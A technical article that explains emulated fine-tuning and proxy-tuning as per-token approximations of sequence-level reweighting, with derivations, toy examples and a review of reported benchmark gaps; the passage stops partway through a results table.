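# Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning as per-token approximations of sequence-level reweighting

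## How a small model's tuning is applied to a large model

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are two names for one method of steering a large language model without changing its weights. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first pre-train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base, or untuned, model. They then fine-tune the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples or human judgements so that it answers questions, follows instructions or writes code. Fine-tuning is expensive when a model has tens of billions of parameters, and outsiders cannot do it at all if the developer keeps the weights private. An alternative is to fine-tune a small model, measure how the tuning changed its predictions, and apply the same change to the large model's predictions at every step of writing.

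The procedure uses a large untuned model (B), a small untuned model (U) and the small model after tuning (T). The same letters also stand for the probabilities these models assign. In a typical case, B is the 70-billion-parameter base model of Meta's Llama 2 family, U is the 7-billion-parameter base model, and T is the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The aim is to imitate the large model after its own fine-tuning, called the directly tuned model, which in this case is the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The theory that justifies the procedure describes whole responses, but the procedure acts on one token at a time, and the two do not in general give the same distribution of text.

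### Tokens, logits and responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Given the prompt and the text so far (together h), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

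P(v | h) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because the constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike.

To write a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

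P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | x, y_1) · P(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) · …

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences that factors into next-token probabilities. The ratio of two models' probabilities for a whole response is therefore the product of their ratios at each token, and its logarithm is the sum of the per-token log ratios.

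### Fine-tuning as reward with a penalty

The theory starts from reinforcement learning, where a reward function r(x, y) scores every response, for instance by predicting how much people would like it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the model with the highest possible average reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

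The usual remedy is to penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point, which goes by the name of the reference model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of the new model's probability over the reference model's, averaged over responses that the new model writes. It is zero only when the two models agree. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

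average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β means a stiffer penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a brief proof, which rewrites the penalised objective for any π as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second has its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_r. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

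The formula also runs backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. Two rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same optimal model, so we can drop it. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, is the implicit reward.

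Any tuned model fits this description, however its developers trained it. If the log-ratio is used as the reward in the solution above, the reference probabilities cancel and the result is the tuned model. Z(x) equals one because the tuned model's probabilities already sum to one. This identity holds even for a model that was tuned badly or trained only to copy worked examples, so it does not show that the log-ratio tracks anything people value. It does split a tuned model into two factors, the reference model and the change that tuning made.

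### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, put that split to use in October 2023. With β set to 1, the small tuned model is T = U · (T/U). They treat U as the carrier of what the model learned in pre-training and the tuned-to-untuned ratio w = T/U as the carrier of what fine-tuning added. Then they swap the small base model for the large one:

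G(y | x) = B(y | x) · w(y | x) / Z(x).

The normalizer Z(x) is no longer one, since the base model B and the untuned model U in the ratio do not cancel. "An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" calls the procedure up-scaling when the base model is larger than the pair that supplies the ratio, and down-scaling when it is smaller. Down-scaling has little practical use because it requires a large model that is already tuned, but the paper uses it to study what a model gains from scale in pre-training and what it gains from scale in fine-tuning.

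G is a distribution over whole responses, and drawing from it directly would require Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly write. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are already 900 million sequences of two tokens. Mitchell and colleagues say plainly that they use instead a "per-timestep approximation of the (intractable) sequence-level partition function", "partition function" being another name for the normalising constant. At each step they multiply the large model's next-token probabilities by the small pair's ratio, and divide by the total over the vocabulary alone:

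S(v | h) = B(v | h) · w(v | h) / Z_t(h), where Z_t(h) = Σ B(u | h) · w(u | h) over every token u in the vocabulary.

Z_t is the local normaliser. It takes one sum over the vocabulary, which is cheap, and its value changes with the text so far.

One published example uses the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place, but its probabilities do not single out the right city. The small base model spreads its probability over the year of birth and two cities. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one, but does not keep to the question. The invented numbers below show the arithmetic for a vocabulary of three tokens.

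| Next token | U | T | w = T/U | B | B · w | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Right city | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Wrong city | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |

The ratio lowers the weight of the year and raises the weights of both cities by the same factor. The large model gives the correct city a higher probability than the other, and the correct city ends with a probability of 0.75. No single model in the table gives it more than 0.45. The local normaliser at this step is 0.84.

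### Proxy-tuning and its ancestor

The same arithmetic had appeared two years earlier with a different purpose. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to keep the model GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the "expert") and another on toxic comments (the "anti-expert"), and shifted the base model's logits by the difference:

softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) ).

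Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the shift. DExperts used α = 2.0 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to steer text towards positive or negative sentiment.

In January 2024 Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, turned this into a substitute for fine-tuning in general. (Alisa Liu is the first author of both papers.) The expert becomes any small tuned model, and the anti-expert becomes the same small model before tuning. With b, t and u for the logits of B, T and U, proxy-tuning draws the next token from

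softmax( b + t − u ).

This is the per-token sampler S in another notation. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, so the shifted logit b + α(t − u) equals log B + α · (log T − log U) plus a constant. Exponentiating gives B · (T/U)^α times a constant, which cancels in the softmax. At α = 1, the standard setting in both methods, the result is B · w divided by Z_t. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning therefore produce the same next-token distribution. The proxy-tuning paper notes that Mitchell and colleagues apply the DExperts equation.

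However, the change of anti-expert changes what the log-ratio means in theory. In DExperts both small models are tuned, so the log-ratio of their probabilities is the difference between two implicit rewards. In proxy-tuning the anti-expert is the model the expert was tuned from, so the log-ratio is a single implicit reward of the kind Rafailov and colleagues describe.

The strength α also has a meaning in terms of reward. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which combines several tuned models by the same kind of product, observes that for whole responses, scaling the log-ratio by a strength is equivalent to dividing β by that strength. Setting α above 1 therefore targets a model whose training allowed it to move further from its reference. This equivalence holds for G, and raising α in the per-token sampler only approximates it.

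Liu and colleagues point out that B · (T/U) can also be written as T · (B/U). This version starts with the small tuned model and uses the ratio between the large and small base models to add the benefit of larger pre-training. In the Yo-Yo Ma table, B/U is 1.2 for the year, 1.4 for the right city and 0.2 for the wrong one. Multiplying T by these numbers gives 0.12, 0.63 and 0.09 again. This grouping makes a weakness easier to see. Where the small base model gives a token almost no probability, B/U can become very large, and a token that none of the models predicts well may end up with a high probability. Mitchell and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting B/U to 1 for every token outside the small tuned model's most likely set.

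### What the methods need

All three models must share a vocabulary, because the formula multiplies their probabilities token by token, but they need not come from the same family. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) loosened the vocabulary requirement by pairing tokens with similar spellings. This let them steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

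Each new token takes one forward pass, or run of the network over the text, through the large model and through each of the two small models. When the small models are much smaller, the total computation is close to that of running the large model alone. Mitchell and colleagues cut the time further by having the small tuned model draft a block of tokens, which the two base models then check in one pass each. This made up-scaling nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the output. This works because the small tuned model and the combined sampler nearly agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few.

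Neither method changes the large model's weights, but both need its probabilities over the vocabulary, and commercial providers may reveal only a few of them. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they could see probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they had to limit the test to multiple-choice questions.

### Three distributions and two errors

There are now three distributions over responses. The methods run the per-token sampler S, the theory of rewards and penalties describes the sequence-level target G, and users would like to have the directly tuned model. Loula and colleagues study the relation between S and G in a more general setting, where they call them the "local" and "global" product of experts, and note that the two differ for most practical scoring functions.

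The difference between S and G is the normalisation error. It comes from dividing by a total at every token instead of once per response, as in the theory, and it could exist even if the small models' ratio were perfect. The difference between G and the directly tuned model is the transfer error. It comes from borrowing the ratio from small models, and it would remain even if we could sample from G exactly. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish between tuning that fails because the target distribution is wrong and tuning that fails because it approximates the right target badly.

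The transfer error would be zero only if fine-tuning multiplied the probability of each whole response by the same factor in the large model as in the small one, up to a constant for each prompt. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the formula to transfer reasoning skills from small models to large ones, proposes a similar hypothesis, that the changes reinforcement learning makes to output probabilities are largely independent of model size.

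The two errors can partly or completely cancel. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses the same logit formula with small models trained on different data, gives a condition for recovering the large target model perfectly: the gap between the two large models' logits must be a linear function of the gap between the small models' logits. If this single-token condition held at the strength in use, S would equal the directly tuned model. G could still differ from both, and the two errors would then cancel exactly. A benchmark that compares the steered model with the directly tuned one measures only the combined effect of the errors, so the size of either error can't be determined from the score alone.

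## What is sampled exactly and what is approximated

The per-token sampler S and the sequence-level target G combine the same three models in the same way and differ only in how they normalise. Algebra can therefore isolate the normalisation error, whereas benchmark scores cannot separate the two errors. The formulas below hold for one fixed prompt, which the notation omits, and the end marker counts as the last token of a response.

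### Two formulas with one numerator

The probability that S writes a whole response y is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in turn. Each token contributes B · w divided by the local normaliser at that step. The base probabilities multiply to B(y), the ratios multiply to w(y), and the normalisers collect underneath:

S(y) = B(y) · w(y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n).

Here n is the length of the response, and Z_t is the local normaliser after its first t − 1 tokens. The target has the same numerator:

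G(y) = B(y) · w(y) / Z.

Dividing one by the other leaves only the normalisers:

S(y) / G(y) = Z / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n).

Z is a single number for the prompt, while the product of local normalisers varies between responses. S therefore gives too much probability to responses with a small product and too little to responses with a large one. A local normaliser is small when B puts most of its probability on tokens that the ratio downweights. S divides by the normaliser so that the next-token probabilities sum to one, which removes the penalty for reaching such a point, whereas G keeps it.

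The overshoots and undershoots balance in the sense that the product of normalisers, averaged over responses sampled from S, equals Z. This is because multiplying S(y) by the product for y gives B(y) · w(y), which sums to Z over all responses. The same identity is why weighting samples from S by this product can correct them.

The same pair of formulas applies to the simpler case of pruning a model's vocabulary at each step, for instance to the k most likely tokens. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this common practice in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. Pruning amounts to a ratio of 1 for the tokens that stay and 0 for the rest. Normalising once over whole strings preserves the relative probabilities of the surviving strings, but normalising at each step can change them. In the paper's toy model, with four letters and k = 2, the string ab is more probable than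 ba, and per-step normalisation reverses the order.

### The look-ahead factor

Like any distribution over responses, G can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. The probability of token v after text h, G(v | h), is the total probability under G of all responses that begin with h followed by v, divided by the total for all responses that begin with h.

Each such response consists of h, then v, then some continuation c, and its B · w splits into a factor for each part. The factor for h is the same in every term, so it cancels, as does Z. The factor for v stays. The continuations leave a sum:

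F(hv) = Σ B(c | hv) · w(c | hv) over every continuation c.

This is the look-ahead factor, the expected product of all later ratios if B continues from hv. The true next-token probability under G is then

G(v | h) = B(v | h) · w(v | h) · F(hv) / Σ B(u | h) · w(u | h) · F(hu),

with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary. Crossing out F gives the formula for S.

The denominator is the look-ahead factor of h itself, so F obeys a simple recursion:

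F(h) = Σ B(u | h) · w(u | h) · F(hu).

F equals 1 once a response is complete, because no ratios remain, and working backwards to the bare prompt gives Z. Any factor shared by every candidate token cancels from the formula for G, so S is wrong at a step only if F differs between the candidates. But computing F exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is also what makes Z infeasible to compute.

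Other work has derived this factor under other names. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) study how to sample one token at a time from a base model multiplied by any function that scores whole responses. Their optimal "twist function" is the score for the current token times the expected product of later scores under the base model, which is w · F in the present notation. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding theorem for a single model whose whole-response probabilities are raised to a power. The correct next-token probability is the powered token probability times a term for future completions, and the token-level shortcut matches it only at the last token.

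G depends only on w(y), the ratio for the whole response, whereas S depends on how that total is divided among the tokens. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, describe the extreme case, a reward that is zero for every token except the last. With that reward, token-by-token sampling draws every earlier token exactly as the reference model would. They prove that a reward model trained only to compare complete responses can give partial ones any score, so such training does not rule this case out.

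A tuned-to-untuned ratio is better behaved, because T is also a model that generates text token by token. If the small untuned model U continues from any prefix, the expected product of later ratios is Σ U · (T/U) = Σ T = 1, so no lookahead correction is needed under U. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets the log-ratio as an advantage, which is consistent with this result. But F is an expectation under B, whose continuations may be quite different from U's.

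### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, first a or b, then x or y. (Here x and y are tokens, not a prompt and a response.) The large untuned model B opens with a or b equally often. After a it continues with x 90% of the time, and after b only 10%. The small untuned model U gives every token a probability of 0.5. The small tuned model T also opens with a or b equally often, but follows either one with x 90% of the time. We can think of x as the good ending that tuning promotes, and a as the opening from which the large model usually reaches it.

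The ratio is 1 for both openings, 1.8 for x and 0.2 for y. The look-ahead factors are

F(a) = 0.9 · 1.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 1.64,

F(b) = 0.1 · 1.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.36,

and Z = 0.5 · 1.64 + 0.5 · 0.36 = 1. The local normaliser is 1 at the first step. At the second it equals F, since only one token remains.

| Response | B | w | G | Z_1 · Z_2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.494 |
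| ay | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.006 |
| bx | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.250 |
| by | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.250 |

Under G, 82% of responses start with a, compared with only 50% under S. At the first step, the small models' ratio is the same for both openings, so S keeps B's probabilities, and it can't revise that choice at the second step. After b, the large model strongly favours y and the ratio favours x by the same factor, so S ends in x half the time. Overall, responses end in x 90% of the time under G and 74.4% of the time under S.

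Suppose the directly tuned model were identical to G, so that the transfer error was zero, and a benchmark score was the percentage of responses ending in x. The untuned large model would score 50%, the directly tuned model 90% and the steered model 74.4%. The steered model would therefore close 61% of the gap between the other two (24.4 of 40 percentage points). The remaining 39% would come entirely from normalising at each token.

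So the normalisation error alone can produce a gap. The example doesn't show that this happens in practice, because its numbers are chosen so that the large model's two openings lead to opposite endings while the small models don't distinguish between them. How often such cases occur in real text has to be measured.

### The problem that S solves exactly

S is an approximation to G, but it is also the exact solution of a narrower problem. Given the text so far, look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

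average of log w(v | h) under q − KL(q ‖ B(· | h)).

This is the penalised objective behind both methods, with β = 1, the log-ratio as the reward and a single token in place of the response. The rewriting that proved the exact solution for whole responses turns it into

log Z_t − KL(q ‖ S(· | h)).

This is largest exactly when q equals S. So if nothing after the next token matters, S is the best balance at every step between following the ratio and staying close to B.

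Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for methods that draw several partial responses and weight them. The next-token proposal that minimizes the variance of the weights over a single step is proportional to the base probability times the twist function. If the twist is the product of ratios so far, that proposal is S. They also show that it is no longer optimal when the weighting happens only every few tokens. The best proposal then has to choose the whole block of tokens jointly, which is usually intractable.

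For whole responses, the same rewriting gives, for any distribution π,

average of log w(y) under π − KL(π ‖ B) = log Z − KL(π ‖ G).

Now put S in the place of π. The left side becomes the average of log(B · w / S), and by the first formula of this section B · w / S is the product of the local normalisers. Rearranging gives the size of the normalisation error:

KL(S ‖ G) = log Z − average of (log Z_1 + … + log Z_n) over responses from S.

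The divergence is therefore the penalised reward that S loses by choosing each token separately. In the two-token example, log Z is 0. Half of S's responses begin with a and have a log-normaliser of 0.49, and the other half begin with b and have one of −1.02. The average is −0.26, so KL(S ‖ G) is 0.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The large model without steering would reach −0.51 on the same objective, so S achieves about half of G's gain over it.

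The error can grow with response length. If a response consisted of ten independent rounds of the two-token example, the divergence would be ten times as large, 2.6 nats. Gareev and colleagues prove that, for some language models, the divergence between local and global normalisation under pruning grows at least in proportion to the maximum length, in either direction. They also prove that this divergence is at most the maximum length times log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest share of probability that pruning ever leaves.

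A closely analogous bound holds here. If every response has n tokens and every local normaliser lies between m and M, the divergence is at most n · log(M/m). This worst-case bound doesn't show how much the normalisers vary with real models. If they stay close to 1 at most steps, or if high and low values tend to offset each other within a response, the divergence can remain small even for long texts.

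### When the two agree

Dividing S by G showed that they are equal exactly when the product Z_1 · … · Z_n is the same for every response that can occur. If that product is always some number c, then S(y) = B(y) · w(y)/c, and c must equal Z because the probabilities under S sum to one.

If the large model is the small untuned model (B = U) and α = 1, then B · w = U · T/U = T. The local normaliser at each step is the sum of T's probabilities, which is 1, and Z is 1 for the same reason, so S, G and T are the same distribution. Mitchell and colleagues note that equal model sizes give back the original tuned model. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) states more generally, for other sequence models, that a locally normalised model is also globally normalised, with log Z = 0, when every local log-normaliser is zero. Developers can train a model towards this state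 by penalising the square of its log-normaliser, but the ordinary training of a small chat model does not do this for the normalisers that arise when it is paired with a larger base model.

We can be more precise about what moves a local normaliser away from 1. Z_t is the average, under U, of (B/U) · (T/U). Each of the two fractions averages 1 under U, so

Z_t = 1 + the covariance of B/U and T/U under U.

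The normaliser is above 1 where size and tuning raise the same tokens, and below 1 where one raises the tokens that the other lowers. In the Yo-Yo Ma table it was 0.84, mainly because the large model raised the probability of the year of birth a little and tuning lowered it sharply. The normaliser is exactly 1 where the two base models agree or tuning changed nothing, so only steps where both size and tuning alter the prediction can contribute to the normalisation error.

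**When the answer is a single token**, the only local normaliser depends on the prompt alone and equals Z, so S = G at any strength and for any three models. The GPT-3.5 experiment in the proxy-tuning paper is an example. Liu and colleagues used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about the news, reweighted only the letters A to D and chose the most probable one. Any shortfall against a directly tuned GPT-3.5 on that test would have to come from the small models' ratio or from the limited access to GPT-3.5's probabilities.

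This case is narrow. Even a one-word answer often takes several tokens, and a letter that follows a page of written reasoning is the last token of a long response. S and G agree on that token given the text before it, but they may have produced different reasoning.

The normalisers can vary while their product stays the same for every response. This happens most simply when each Z_t depends only on the position. It also happens when differences at one step cancel differences at another. Suppose responses have three tokens and the first normaliser is 1. The next two are 2 and 1 if the response opens with *a*, but 1 and 2 if it opens with *b*. The product is 2 either way and F is 2 after both openings, so S equals G even though the second and third normalisers depend on the opening token.

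Even if every local normaliser were the same number c, their product over n tokens would be c to the power n, which is constant only if all responses have the same length or c is 1. If c is below 1, S gives long responses too much probability compared with G, and if c is above 1, it gives them too little. Pruning always has normalisers of at most 1, and Gareev and colleagues did find that local normalisation led to longer text in their experiments with Pythia, a family of open models. With a tuned-to-untuned ratio, the normalisers can be above or below 1, so any such bias could favour either long or short responses.

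### Strengths other than 1

Raising the ratio to a power α makes S and G differ even when the large model is the same as the small untuned one (B = U). The numerator is then U^(1−α) · T^α, which sums to 1 over the vocabulary only at α = 0, where S and G are both U, and at α = 1, where they are both T.

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) try to find the best penalty β without training a new model for each value. They prove that the optimal models for different values of β are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and one aligned model, meaning products of the two models' probabilities raised to different powers. The proof concerns whole responses, but they sample from a per-token version of the mixture. Their experiments include strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

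Wherever T and U differ, the local normaliser is below 1 for α between 0 and 1, and above 1 for α above 1. The more T and U differ, the further the normaliser is from 1. Tuning changes some steps much more than others, so the product of the normalisers depends on which steps a response passes through.

A variant of the two-token example shows this. Let B and U both give every token a probability of 0.5. Let T open with *a* or *b* equally often, then choose *x* 90% of the time after *a* but only 50% of the time after *b*. At α = 1, S and G both open with *a* 50% of the time. At α = 2, the look-ahead factor is 1.64 after *a* and 1 after *b*, so G opens with *a* 62% of the time while S stays at 50%. At α = 0.5, the factors are 0.89 and 1, so G opens with *a* only 47% of the time. A strength above 1 therefore raises G's probability of openings after which tuning made a large difference, and S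 lacks this shift.

The theorem of Ji and colleagues covers a related case, in which a flat distribution replaces U and only one model's probabilities are sharpened. For responses of a fixed length, per-token sharpening is sampling at a low temperature, a standard setting that makes likely tokens more likely. Sharpening whole responses gives extra weight to a token if its continuations include some to which the model assigns very high probability, so the two methods can differ at every position except the last.

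In emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, changing α therefore changes both the target G, as intended, and how far S is from G. A score that rises or falls with α can reflect either change. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 in a separate analysis of proxy-tuning.

### Greedy decoding

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. The proxy-tuning paper used it for its instruction-following tests, but Mitchell and colleagues mostly sampled from S unmodified, at temperature 1.

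Under greedy decoding the local normaliser has no effect, because it divides every candidate token's score by the same positive number and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The normalisation error remains, because S still omits the look-ahead factor F, which differs between candidates. Greedy decoding under S picks the token with the largest B · w, whereas under G's true next-token probabilities it picks the token with the largest B · w · F.

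If B(a) in the two-token example drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and nothing else changes, the first-token scores are 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, so greedy decoding starts with b. After b, x and y tie at 0.18, so the response is bx or by, each with about 11% of G. Starting with b rules out ax, which has 78%. With the look-ahead factor, the first-token scores would have been 0.74 for a and 0.20 for b.

Greedy decoding can therefore make a mild error total. 45% of responses sampled from S would start with a, but none do under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also hide an error. If B(a) were 0.55, it would produce ax, the most probable response under G, even though the probabilities of S and G would be about as far apart as before. A benchmark score computed with greedy decoding is affected only by errors that change which token is most probable.

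Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response under G, even with the correct next-token probabilities. That response maximises B(y) · w(y) over complete texts, but a token can be the most probable next token because it leads to many moderately probable responses, even if the most probable response starts with a different token.

### The same mismatch in GPT-2

The two distributions can also differ sharply with a real language model. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that are probable after both. They generated 200 completions by searching with the per-token product of the two predictions. They scored each completion both by the per-token product normalised at every step and by the product of the two whole-string probabilities.

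Whole-string and per-token scoring ranked the completions differently. Per-step normalisation gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Generic words such as "a" and "my" are likely first tokens after both prompts, so they score well at the first step, and the later steps do not correct for this. As a check, the researchers scored the same completions after a prompt that combines both, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these check scores was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090 for the per-token scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

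This is the same fork as in the two-token example, but in ordinary English, where "a" looks like a fine opening locally but leads to poor continuations. The result comes from one pair of prompts and one small model, in a harsher setting than emulated fine-tuning or proxy-tuning. Chan and colleagues multiplied two full sets of predictions, using the second prompt's probabilities in place of the ratio. The local normaliser is then the probability that two independent draws, one after each prompt, pick the same token, which can be close to 1 where the next word is obvious and close to 0 where it is open. A tuned-to-untuned ratio averages exactly 1 under U at every step, so its normaliser differs from 1 only where size and tuning both change the prediction. The mismatch in GPT-2 shows that natural language contains such forks, but its magnitude can't be used to estimate the mismatch for a Llama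 model steered by a smaller one.

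## The reported gaps in helpfulness, factuality and accuracy

Most of the evidence on how closely steered models match directly tuned ones comes from two sets of experiments, one for each method, on models released in 2023. Several groups tried the idea again in 2025 and 2026 with newer models, mostly from 2024.

The two original papers measure the gap from different baselines. The emulated fine-tuning paper measures how much a larger base model adds to the small tuned model. The proxy-tuning paper measures how much the borrowed tuning adds to the large untuned model, which is the usual meaning of "gap closed". The same responses can therefore score very differently on the two scales.

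### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families. They used base and chat models from Llama-2, with 7 billion (7B) and 70B parameters, and from Falcon, with 7B and 180B. For Llama-1, they used 7B and 65B base models, with the 7B and 33B Vicuna models as the tuned versions. No larger Vicuna existed, so the directly tuned model in this family was only about half the size of the large base model.

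Each system answered 256 prompts from Anthropic-HH, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum for questions about science, history and daily life. The responses were plain samples at temperature 1. GPT-4 scored helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, and factuality by counting the errors. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

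| Models and prompts | Helpfulness, up-scaling | Helpfulness, down-scaling | Factuality, up-scaling | Factuality, down-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, Anthropic-HH | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Llama-1, ELI5 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, Anthropic-HH | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2, ELI5 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Falcon, Anthropic-HH | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −2.39 |
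| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −1.53 |
| Reported average | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

On average, up-scaling gained nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality but only 30% of that in helpfulness, while down-scaling showed the reverse pattern. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that scaling up pre-training mainly improves factual accuracy and scaling up fine-tuning mainly improves helpfulness.

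The helpfulness half of this conclusion holds in all six rows, but the factuality half is less well supported. With Llama-1 on ELI5, down-scaling gained more factuality than up-scaling. With Falcon, the down-scaled model made far more errors than the small tuned model. The reported average of 0.31 is correct only if those two negative entries count as zero, and with their actual values the average would be −0.35. Memory limits forced the researchers to run the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision in the down-scaling test, which they say probably affected quality.

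Up-scaling misses about 70% of the improvement in helpfulness and a third of the improvement in factuality. These differences are small in absolute terms. In a plot of the Llama-2 results on ELI5, all the systems score between roughly 75 and 82 out of 100 for helpfulness, so the 60% of the gain that up-scaling misses there is about four points at most.

**The judge's reliability** matters for differences of this size. Mitchell and colleagues collected 100 answers to ELI5 questions from a Falcon model that made a factual error in about half of its answers. They asked GPT-4 and paid human annotators whether each answer contained any error. The two agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers then determined the correct verdict for 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points.

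If GPT-4 and the humans were both right whenever they agreed, these figures would mean that GPT-4 was correct on about 91% of answers and the humans on about 70%. Those are upper limits, since both can miss the same error. The check also covered only whether an answer contained an error, while the main results are based on the number of errors. For helpfulness, the paper relies on earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge.

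### Code, and two adjustments

Automatic tests check whether code works, so programming problems don't need a judge. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the small Llama-2 chat model solved 12.8%, the large base model 20.7%, the up-scaled model 22.0% and the large chat model 28.0%.

Up-scaling closed 61% of the gap measured from the small chat model, but only 18% of the gap measured from the large base model, solving 36 problems instead of 34. Mitchell and colleagues obtained their reported 84% with a variant that raises B/U, the ratio between the two base models, to the power 1.5. That variant solved 25.6% of the problems, closing 67% of the gap measured from the large base model.

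Unlike raising the strength α, this adjustment amplifies the effect of larger pre-training and leaves the effect of tuning unchanged. On ELI5, it brought the number of factual errors close to that of the large chat model but reduced helpfulness somewhat. Another adjustment, which ignores B/U for unlikely tokens, changed the scores only slightly.

Mitchell and colleagues also tuned one 7B model purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, then combined their implicit rewards with adjustable weights. Changing the weights gave a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and moving to the 70B base model improved that trade-off across the range of weights. They did not tune a 70B model directly for the same mix of aims, so the experiment does not measure the gap between emulated and direct fine-tuning.

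### Proxy-tuning for instructions

Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B Llama-2 base models with the 7B chat and base models, using greedy decoding. They chose existing benchmarks:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of wins.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group, and a classifier measures how often the continuation is toxic.
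- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the open-ended version, two classifiers decide whether an answer is truthful and whether it is informative. In the multiple-choice version, the first letter of the response counts as the answer.

The last two columns follow from the scores in the paper.

| Benchmark | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed at 70B | Gap closed at 13B |
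|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (% wins) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 95% |
| GSM (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 77% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
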